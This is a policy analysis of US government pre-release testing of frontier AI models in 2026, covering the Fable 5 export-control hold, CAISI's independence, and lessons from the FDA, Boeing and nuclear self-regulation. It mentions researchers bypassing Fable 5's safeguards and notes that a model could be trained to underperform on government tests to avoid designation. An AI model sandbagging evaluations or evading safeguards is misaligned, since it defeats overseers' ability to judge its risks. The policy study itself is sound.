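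A developer can avoid most of that delay by starting early. A company that spends a month on its own final tests can let officials test the model during the same month and lose little time. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Starting early is harder when a capability appears unexpectedly at the end, as in the hospital case.

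The median model to take the lead on the capability index kept by the research organisation Epoch AI has held it for about seven weeks. A developer that waited the full 30 days while its rivals did not could therefore lose about 60% of the time it would typically have the best model to sell. If they all waited, each would keep roughly the same lead, and customers would get every model a month later.

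### A framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials finished the framework by 1 August 2026. A few days later, as the White House prepared to brief companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor pointed out that if the text stayed private, companies outside the briefing would struggle to decide whether to take part.

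The text stayed private. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish it in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), and CBS News found later that week that the White House had given no publication date. Protect Democracy's lawsuit then produced 132 pages of government records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that later in the autumn the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

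Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and hackers could learn what officials are worried about. But nobody could cheat by knowing how many days the NSA has to answer, or whom to contact about a mistake. Keeping these details secret makes reviews slower for any company that has not been through one.

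Secrecy also makes mistakes slower to correct. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place, so outside researchers cannot point out a bad test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests copying the export rules for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials would keep their detailed tests classified but publish a rough threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers could tell in advance whether to expect a review.

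### Two holds on releases in June 2026

Two cases from June 2026, both involving the government, help test ARI's claim that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on "unspecified criteria".

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted both models under export-control law. The order, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off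 both models for everyone.

The department acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The department and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method exposed no such abilities. Fable 5 had found some software flaws and, in one case, written code to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code.

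Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, so its own tests are not conclusive. It also says that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account. The government has published no comparable evidence for its view.

The officials lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, about 100 according to reports that Engadget cites. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, and the department removed the remaining controls, which had lasted 18 days. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

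The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was milder. On 26 June, OpenAI said it was postponing the full public launch at the government's request and giving the model only to a small group of partners, whose details it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step and said such oversight should not become permanent (The Straits Times, *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after announcing the delay.

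| | Decision time | Time to take effect | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspension | At most three days after release | The same day | 18 days, and one more to restore access |
| GPT-5.6 limited launch | Not public | Immediately, at launch | 13 days |
| Framework under the June order | 60 days to design | Companies were still waiting for details in early August | Not applicable |

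These cases support only part of ARI's claim. The government forced one developer to withdraw a model already on sale and persuaded another to delay a launch. Both models were widely available within three weeks. Two cases in a month might justify "regularly", but they do not show that officials have kept any model off the market for long. There could be other cases, since companies do not have to disclose reviews. Altman called the government's later review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News, but outsiders can learn little from that about how the review went.

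ARI's argument about the criteria is stronger. In June the framework did not exist, and there was no public standard for how serious a failed safeguard had to be before the government would step in. In a post quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds a lot like licensing, and the president's order forbids turning the voluntary process into licensing. Export-control law gave officials something close to a veto over releases, which they do not have under the voluntary arrangements.

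The Fable 5 case also suggests that cooperation isn't always fast. The quickest decision in either case was a government order, which took effect the same day. Cooperation came afterwards, when Anthropic negotiated with the White House and the Commerce Department for weeks, according to CyberScoop. The order's speed was valuable if the government was right about the danger. But if Anthropic was right, users around the world lost the model for nearly three weeks over something they could have done with competitors' products.

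A standard both sides had already accepted would probably have shortened the argument. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which scores a method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much it lets someone do that existing tools do not, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's method would score low on the first point by Anthropic's account, because weaker models could do the same things, but high by the government's. CAISI could have checked this by giving the weaker models the same tasks, which might have taken a few days.

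ARI's proposed 72-hour limit on emergency orders would also make a mistake less likely to last for weeks, while still letting the government act quickly. Under that rule, the order of Friday 12 June would have expired on Monday 15 June unless officials had asked a court to extend it. The order would then have stayed in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

### Adding an outside assessor

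In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the June order for letting the director of the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. If the tests are bad, experts outside the government are in no position to notice. The criticism slightly overstates the director's control, because other departments help to build the tests and the director must consult several officials, although all of them are part of the same administration.

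Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud computing services for federal use.

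The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A centre that depends on the department for income might hesitate to report that the NSA's tests are poor, but its staff could still find technical errors that nobody has a reason to hide.

Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that the NSA wrongly designates one model in five, and each mistake delays a release by 30 days. Mistakes would then add an average delay of six days per model. An assessor that prevented every mistake but took two weeks over each model would add more delay than it removed.

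So if the assessor worked after the NSA, the main argument for it would have to be that it catches dangerous models the NSA missed. If it tested at the same time as the NSA, it could add almost no delay. But that would require more people who can test frontier models, and CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects such people to be the scarcest resource. CFR also warns that a certificate issued at one moment is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. For example, any earlier test of Fable 5's safeguards went out of date when Anthropic replaced its filter in June.

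Liu's other proposal could save time. She wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network could then work out in advance whether it qualifies, and officials would not have to assess each customer from scratch. The criteria might also address Altman's complaint in June about "the idea of the government picking the customers".

### What deadlines did to drug review

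The United States has already tried to speed up drug safety reviews by giving the reviewers more money and a deadline. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses them to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA aims to act on most applications within a set time, originally 12 months for ordinary drugs and six for those that promise a major advance.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found in 2003 that the amount of money for staff affected review times more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

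CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year and has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. If each of the Accord's six signers paid a fee of $5 million a year, CAISI's budget would rise to $40 million. Carpenter's evidence suggests that an extra $30 million a year from Congress would speed up reviews about as much as the fees would, without making CAISI depend on the companies it tests.

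In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found a less welcome effect of the deadlines: the FDA began to approve many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
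|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The maker stops selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The first row gives odds 5.5 times as high, so if 3% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn for safety reasons, about 15% of those approved just before the deadline would be. Because withdrawals are rare, the confidence interval is very wide. The true figure could be from about 4% to 46%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

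The study also cannot prove that the deadline caused the problems. Drugs with complicated evidence may take longer to review and turn out to be more dangerous. FDA staff challenged the data in a letter to the same journal, and the researchers replied that the pattern remained after they made corrections. The most likely explanation is still that some reviewers approved a drug with questions unanswered because time was running out.

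Reviewers of AI models would face the same pressure with much less time. Under a 30-day limit, testers who find a failed safeguard on day 28 have two days to confirm it, explain it to the developer and check a repair. A wrong decision could also be harder to correct if the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot retrieve every copy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut it off within hours, as Anthropic did.

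The two systems also differ in what happens when reviewers miss a deadline. If the FDA misses one, the drug stays off the market, so the company has a strong reason to help the reviewers finish. Under both the June order and OpenAI's proposal for compulsory CAISI testing, the developer can release the model before the review is finished.

The FDA can extend its deadline by three months when a company submits major new data late in a review. An AI review could allow a shorter version, such as a single ten-day extension if the testers describe a specific unsolved problem in writing. With that extension, the testers would have 12 days instead of two to check the repair to the safeguard that fails on day 28.

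## Whether cooperation earns trust or weakens the regulator's independence

A developer and a testing body can come to trust each other while the public trusts both of them less. Their trust in each other grows through ordinary dealings, as the testers keep the company's secrets, the company hands over a model when promised, and both sides spend less time with lawyers. The public sees almost none of this and has to judge by what the two sides publish, who works for whom, and what happens when something goes wrong.

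Suppose a testing body finds a failed safeguard but leaves it out of its report because the developer has promised to fix it. The developer fixes it and shares more information next time. Each side has better reason to trust the other. But if a newspaper obtains an earlier draft that mentions the failure, readers have reason to doubt every report in which the testing body found no problems, including the accurate ones.

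More public trust isn't always an improvement. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. As a hypothetical example for a reader of test reports, suppose one model in five has a serious fault, and testers find such a fault 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm.

- If they publish every fault they find, a model with a clean report has about a 5% chance of having a serious fault.
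- If they keep quiet about half the faults they find, the chance is about 13%.
- If they never publish a bad result, the chance is 20%, the same as if nobody had tested the model.

A clean report looks the same in all three cases, so readers can judge it only by the testers' record. If a testing body regularly publishes results its partners dislike, readers have some reason to believe its favourable results.

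### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of a regulator trusting a company too much involves the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency doesn't have enough staff to check every part, so the law lets it authorise a manufacturer's own employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed these employees itself. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's programme, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them.

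In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which found that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, a result he called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. Boeing later asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had made the software much more powerful.

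The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected. In one case, the engineers thought fragments from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables, and in another they were worried about lightning protection on the larger 787. Neither problem caused the crashes, but both cases suggest that managers had come to give the company's view more weight than their own staff's. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

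Other regulators trusted the FAA less because it had trusted Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. China grounded the MAX the next day and Europe the day after that, both before the United States did. European regulators had usually relied heavily on the FAA's certification, but they insisted on their own review before they let the MAX fly again.

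Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the employees a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf. Those employees can speak to FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with their work can face fines. Manufacturers must disclose details of safety-critical systems, including software that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review critical design features itself before it can delegate the checking.

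Congress did not end delegation, probably because the FAA could not have replaced so many specialists. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that managers could still punish an employee through decisions about pay and layoffs.

Much of this applies to AI. The developer knows its product far better than the government does, has a reason to hurry when a rival makes progress, and can change the product after officials have reviewed it, as Boeing did with MCAS. The closest match to Boeing's authorised employees is the evaluator or auditor who works inside a developer and depends on it for pay. Government testing bodies avoid that conflict of interest by using their own staff.

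AI testing bodies have much less power than the FAA, which could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX. They have no such power to delegate to a company, so they cannot repeat that particular mistake. But the FAA's failure is a warning that legal powers alone won't keep a regulator independent. The FAA also had decades of engineering standards to measure Boeing against, whereas AI testers are still working out theirs. A plane crash is impossible to hide and independent investigators look into it, but if a testing body dropped a finding about an AI model, it might never come out.

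### The American testing body in 2026

The pressure on the FAA's engineers came from a company. CAISI has had more trouble with politicians.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center, but he was out within four days. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. According to the department's account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring process when officials decided against appointing him.

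If the Post is right, officials objected to Burns's link to Anthropic, which had fallen out of favour, rather than to hiring from developers in general, which a testing body could reasonably rule out. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Burns had already given up his Anthropic shares. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, once led model alignment work at OpenAI and was still in his post in July. A tester who reaches the same conclusion about the officials' motives might hesitate to publish a result that makes Anthropic look good or one of its rivals look bad.

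The next director, Chris Fall, left after three months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

In June, officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the president's new order on frontier models. The pause came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports.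 He also complained that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

The Associated Press reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had "stopped publishing its research". The claim about research is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, came out on 8 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed later that month. The center has also kept publishing guidance, including the incident practices in October and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened that draft for public comment on 24 November.

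The center seems to have stopped publishing reviews of American models. In late 2024 it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but in mid-November 2026 all the model assessments in NIST's recent AI news were of Chinese models. So the public can read the government's assessments of models from companies that have no agreement with it, but not of models from its partners.

The Kimi K3 report shows that testers can publish useful results about hacking without giving instructions for it, although secrecy can be sensible. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The pause in reports was supposed to last while officials carried out the June order. They finished the order's testing framework by 1 August, but the reports had not resumed three months later.

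Some findings have reached the public through a company instead. In October Scale AI released a chemistry test it had developed with the center, along with results for about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models usually answered a question even when they recognised that the answer could have harmful uses. The finding is useful, but Scale is an odd substitute for a government publisher because Meta, which signed the White House Accord, bought 49% of it in 2025.

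### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI, according to CNA, which cited The Information. Neither outlet confirmed that the three had moved. In November, sources told the Associated Press of a request to report informally.

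The coordination problem was probably real. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders competed to influence the decision to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The center seems to have tested the technology days before the order, but its results apparently had little effect. Independent testing doesn't help the public if nobody consults the testers. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

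But testers who report to the people making the decision may learn which answer those people want. The reporting line also depends on who holds office. The White House replaced Cairncross in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports. Jay Clayton temporarily took over his job, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton also runs the Super Intelligence Force. If the plan went ahead, three senior testers would therefore report partly to an official who is responsible for American leadership in AI as well as safety.

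The center already had mixed duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The FAA once had a similar conflict. Congress removed its duty to promote aviation in 1996, although the MAX case suggests that this alone did not change how FAA managers saw their job.

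This fits the usual theory of regulatory capture poorly, because there is no public evidence that developers asked for the pause. OpenAI had called for a stronger center only days before news of the pause broke. Developers may still benefit from the silence, but benefit alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

### Unflattering results from the British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has several of the same weaknesses. It is part of a government department and depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Yet in August and September 2026 it published results that reflected badly on models from companies that cooperate with it. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found.

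This counts against the view that a testing body that needs permission will soften its findings, and against the view that independence depends only on distance from politicians. Jade Leung, who argued in 2018 that companies should lead at first, is now the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute has kept publishing although her second job gives it access to the top of government.

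Still, outsiders see only the results the institute chose to release. They don't know how many it held back or whether a company persuaded it to change the wording. Some bad news also makes a developer look good, because customers who read that a model is alarmingly good at hacking learn that it is powerful. A report that the developer's safeguards fail is a better test of the institute's independence. The next test will be whether the companies it criticised keep giving it their new models as early, and with as much access, as before.

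### What people say they trust

Surveys suggest that the public starts out doubtful about both AI developers and regulators. The Pew Research Center asked Americans about companies and the government in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and about the country as a whole in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed people in the UK for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025).

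| Survey and date of interviews | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, United States, August 2024 | How much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
| Pew, United States, August 2024 | How much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, United States, spring 2025 | How much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44% trusted it, 47% did not |
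| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, UK, autumn 2024 | How important it was for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm | 88% said it was important |

The wording of survey questions matters a good deal. The share of Americans who doubted their country's ability to regulate AI was 15 points lower in Pew's second survey than in its first. A new president took office between the surveys, which may have changed some minds. But the first question was about "the government" and the second about "the United States", and people may well judge their country more kindly than its government.

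The British answer shows that people want officials to be able to stop a harmful product, which the AI Security Institute cannot do. Those people might still not trust officials to use that power well.

All these interviews took place before the break-ins of 2026, and none of the questions in the table mentioned testing agreements, so they can't show whether cooperation earns public trust. A researcher could test this by randomly dividing people into three groups and asking them all how safe they thought a model was. The researcher would tell the first group nothing about testing, the second that a government body had examined the model, and the third that the same body had examined it and had also recently criticised the company. If O'Neill is right about what people should want, the third group ought to trust a clean report most.

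### Which safeguards made a difference

| Safeguard | FAA and Boeing before the crashes | CAISI in 2026 | UK institute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to publish | The FAA could not publish test results it had never seen | Officials paused reports on model reviews | It publishes criticism of its partners' models |
| Secure funding | About 45 staff oversaw 1,500 Boeing employees | About $15 million, including part of a loan | Almost six times as much |
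| Staff rules | Boeing chose and paid many of the people doing the checks | Officials removed a director within days | Developers do not pay its testers |
| Power to refuse | It could withhold a certificate | It cannot stop a release | It cannot stop a release |

The funding figures come from Transformer, which also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, so the gap with Britain looks smaller than in the Associated Press's figures.

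Three cases are too few to prove much, but the power to refuse does not explain why their outcomes differed. The FAA had that power and failed, while the British institute has done fairly well without it. Freedom to publish seems to matter more, at least for public trust. A testing body can also make a smaller refusal by declining to put its name to a test when the developer has given it an old version of the model or too little time.

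Congress could make some of these protections more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and up to $20 million a year, and order a study of whether the center should leave NIST. A stronger law could require the center to publish a summary of each review within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with anything dangerous in a classified annex. It could also require the president to tell Congress why he was removing a director. American law already requires this for inspectors general, who look for waste and misconduct inside agencies, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without the required notice.

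The best evidence of capture would come from comparing testers' drafts with the published reviews. Suppose a testing body keeps a dated copy of every draft, and an outside inspector reads the drafts of 40 reviews. She finds that 20 of them report serious faults in the AI systems tested, but 12 of those faults are missing from the published versions. She would then need to find out who asked for each cut and why. Some cuts might have been sensible, because the details would have helped an attacker. If most of the others followed a developer's complaint, that would be strong evidence of capture by industry. If they followed a call from the White House, the problem would be political interference, which new rules on lobbying or on testers taking jobs with developers would do little to fix.

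## Whether cooperation lasts when firms compete

A developer that trusts the officials it works with can still break a promise to them because a rival is about to launch. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a 2019 paper in which Amanda Askell and colleagues call this "a collective action problem". All the developers would be better off if they cooperated on safety, but each believes it does better by not cooperating.

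### Two developers and a costly test

Suppose two developers, A and B, each expect to earn $120 million from their next model. Each can run a month-long safety test, which costs it $30 million in lost sales. If only one skips the test, it launches first and takes $50 million of business from the other. An untested model may cause an accident that turns customers against both companies, so each untested model costs each developer $25 million on average. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

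| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the test | 90, 90 | 15, 145 |
| A skips the test | 145, 15 | 70, 70 |

If B runs the test, A earns 145 by skipping it and only 90 by running it. If B skips the test, A earns 70 by skipping it and only 15 by running it. A is 55 better off skipping in both cases, and so is B. So they both skip and earn 70 each, although they would have earned 90 each if both had run the test.

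A $60 million penalty for skipping the test changes this, because a company is then $5 million better off running the test, whatever the other company does. If the regulator catches only half of the companies that skip, the penalty has to be more than $110 million to make running the test the better choice.

Assurance that the rival will comply is less reliable. Even if A is certain that B will run the test, A still earns more by skipping it. Assurance helps only when companies would rather comply as long as everyone else does. Suppose a company that skips the test while its rival runs it looks reckless and loses $60 million in goodwill, but neither loses goodwill if both skip. Skipping alone now earns 85, less than the 90 from running the test. With these figures, A will run the test if it is at least 92% sure that B will too.

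That is a lot of confidence to have in a competitor, and it is harder to reach when there are more of them. If A had five rivals and any one of them skipping would do the same damage, being 98% sure of each would leave A only about 90% sure of all five (0.98⁵). Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice therefore matters even to companies that did sign.

Competition also weakens developers' promises to government. In the earlier example of a relational contract, a close rival could raise a developer's gain from skipping a test from 100 to 200. That is more than the 180 that future cooperation is worth to the developer, so it would no longer have enough reason to keep its promise.

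The result depends heavily on how much a company thinks its own accident would cost it. If each untested model cost each developer more than $80 million, both would run the test even if there were no penalty for skipping it. Some disagreements about whether AI companies can police themselves are about how large this cost is.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two other industries promised to police themselves after a disaster, with different results.

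In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association later introduced a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to principles and management practices on safety and pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by the business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested the programme using government data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 American plants between 1987 and 1996. It compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

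King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. In those years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the practices. A company could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the study's data missed. Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than similar plants outside the programme, but had far fewer accidents. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion costs the owner much more than a slow leak.

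The nuclear industry's programme followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Within months, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its inspection teams, which included engineers from other companies' plants, visited each plant regularly and graded it. INPO's president presented the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private meeting, so an executive with a poor grade had to hear it in front of his peers.

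The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), mainly through interviews and documents. He credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement in the 1980s. Emergency automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two per reactor a year by the early 1990s. But every company belonged to INPO, so Rees had no comparison group, and government rules also became much stricter after Three Mile Island.

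His title refers to the companies' shared fate. Another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. Under federal law, all operators must also contribute if one reactor's accident causes more damage than its own insurance covers.

Sharing costs does not solve the problem alone, because it makes carelessness more tempting. In the game, suppose an untested model does $50 million of damage. The company that skipped the test gains $30 million by skipping if it bears all the damage, and $55 million if the two companies split it. But sharing the cost also gives each company a reason to watch the other. Nuclear plant operators could act on that reason because INPO let them inspect each other's plants.

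They also had a regulator behind them. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but pressure from peers had little effect until the regulator used its power. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives soon left.

| | Chemicals under Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear power under INPO | Frontier AI under the White House Accord |
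|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the companies? | Mostly the companies themselves | Teams that include rivals' engineers | Internal teams and auditors that the companies hire |
| Who pays for one company's accident? | Mostly that company | All the operators, above a certain amount | Mostly that company, although all may face new rules |
| What happens to a poor performer? | Little | A bad grade in front of its peers, and possibly a shutdown | The Accord sets no penalty |
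| Do the companies compete for customers? | Yes | Very little at the time | Yes, intensely |

AI companies can learn only a limited amount from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because most nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies that sold electricity at regulated prices. An operator that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but its customers could not move to a rival. INPO therefore shows that companies can police each other when they share a danger and a strict regulator, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would do so if they could lose their customers in a month.

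### How companies kept their 2023 promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on topics including testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that the companies had kept them.

The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the scores they disagreed on. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. Five of the six companies that signed the White House Accord were in the study, and the other four scored 80% (Anthropic), 77% (Google), 67% (Meta) and 50% (Nvidia).

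The averages hide large differences between promises.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Protect model weights from theft (at least one of three measures) | 5 |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
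| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also advertises the models. Wang and colleagues make the same point about market incentives. Far fewer companies showed that they had taken measures that cost money and attract no customers, such as protecting model weights. This is roughly what the two-firm game predicts.

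Other explanations are possible. A zero means that the researchers didn't find adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what they did. A company might protect its model weights well without publishing how. The scores could also be too generous, since many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound although they made no models that produce either. The study also can't show whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway.

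The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. Membership may create some of the peer pressure that INPO relied on. But the Forum's members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write safety reports, so size could explain much of the gap.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the promises, which were vague and had no system for checking them. They recommend specific commitments and a public report on progress, perhaps six months later. The Accord's deadlines and auditors improve on the 2023 promises, but its signers have not promised to publish such a report.

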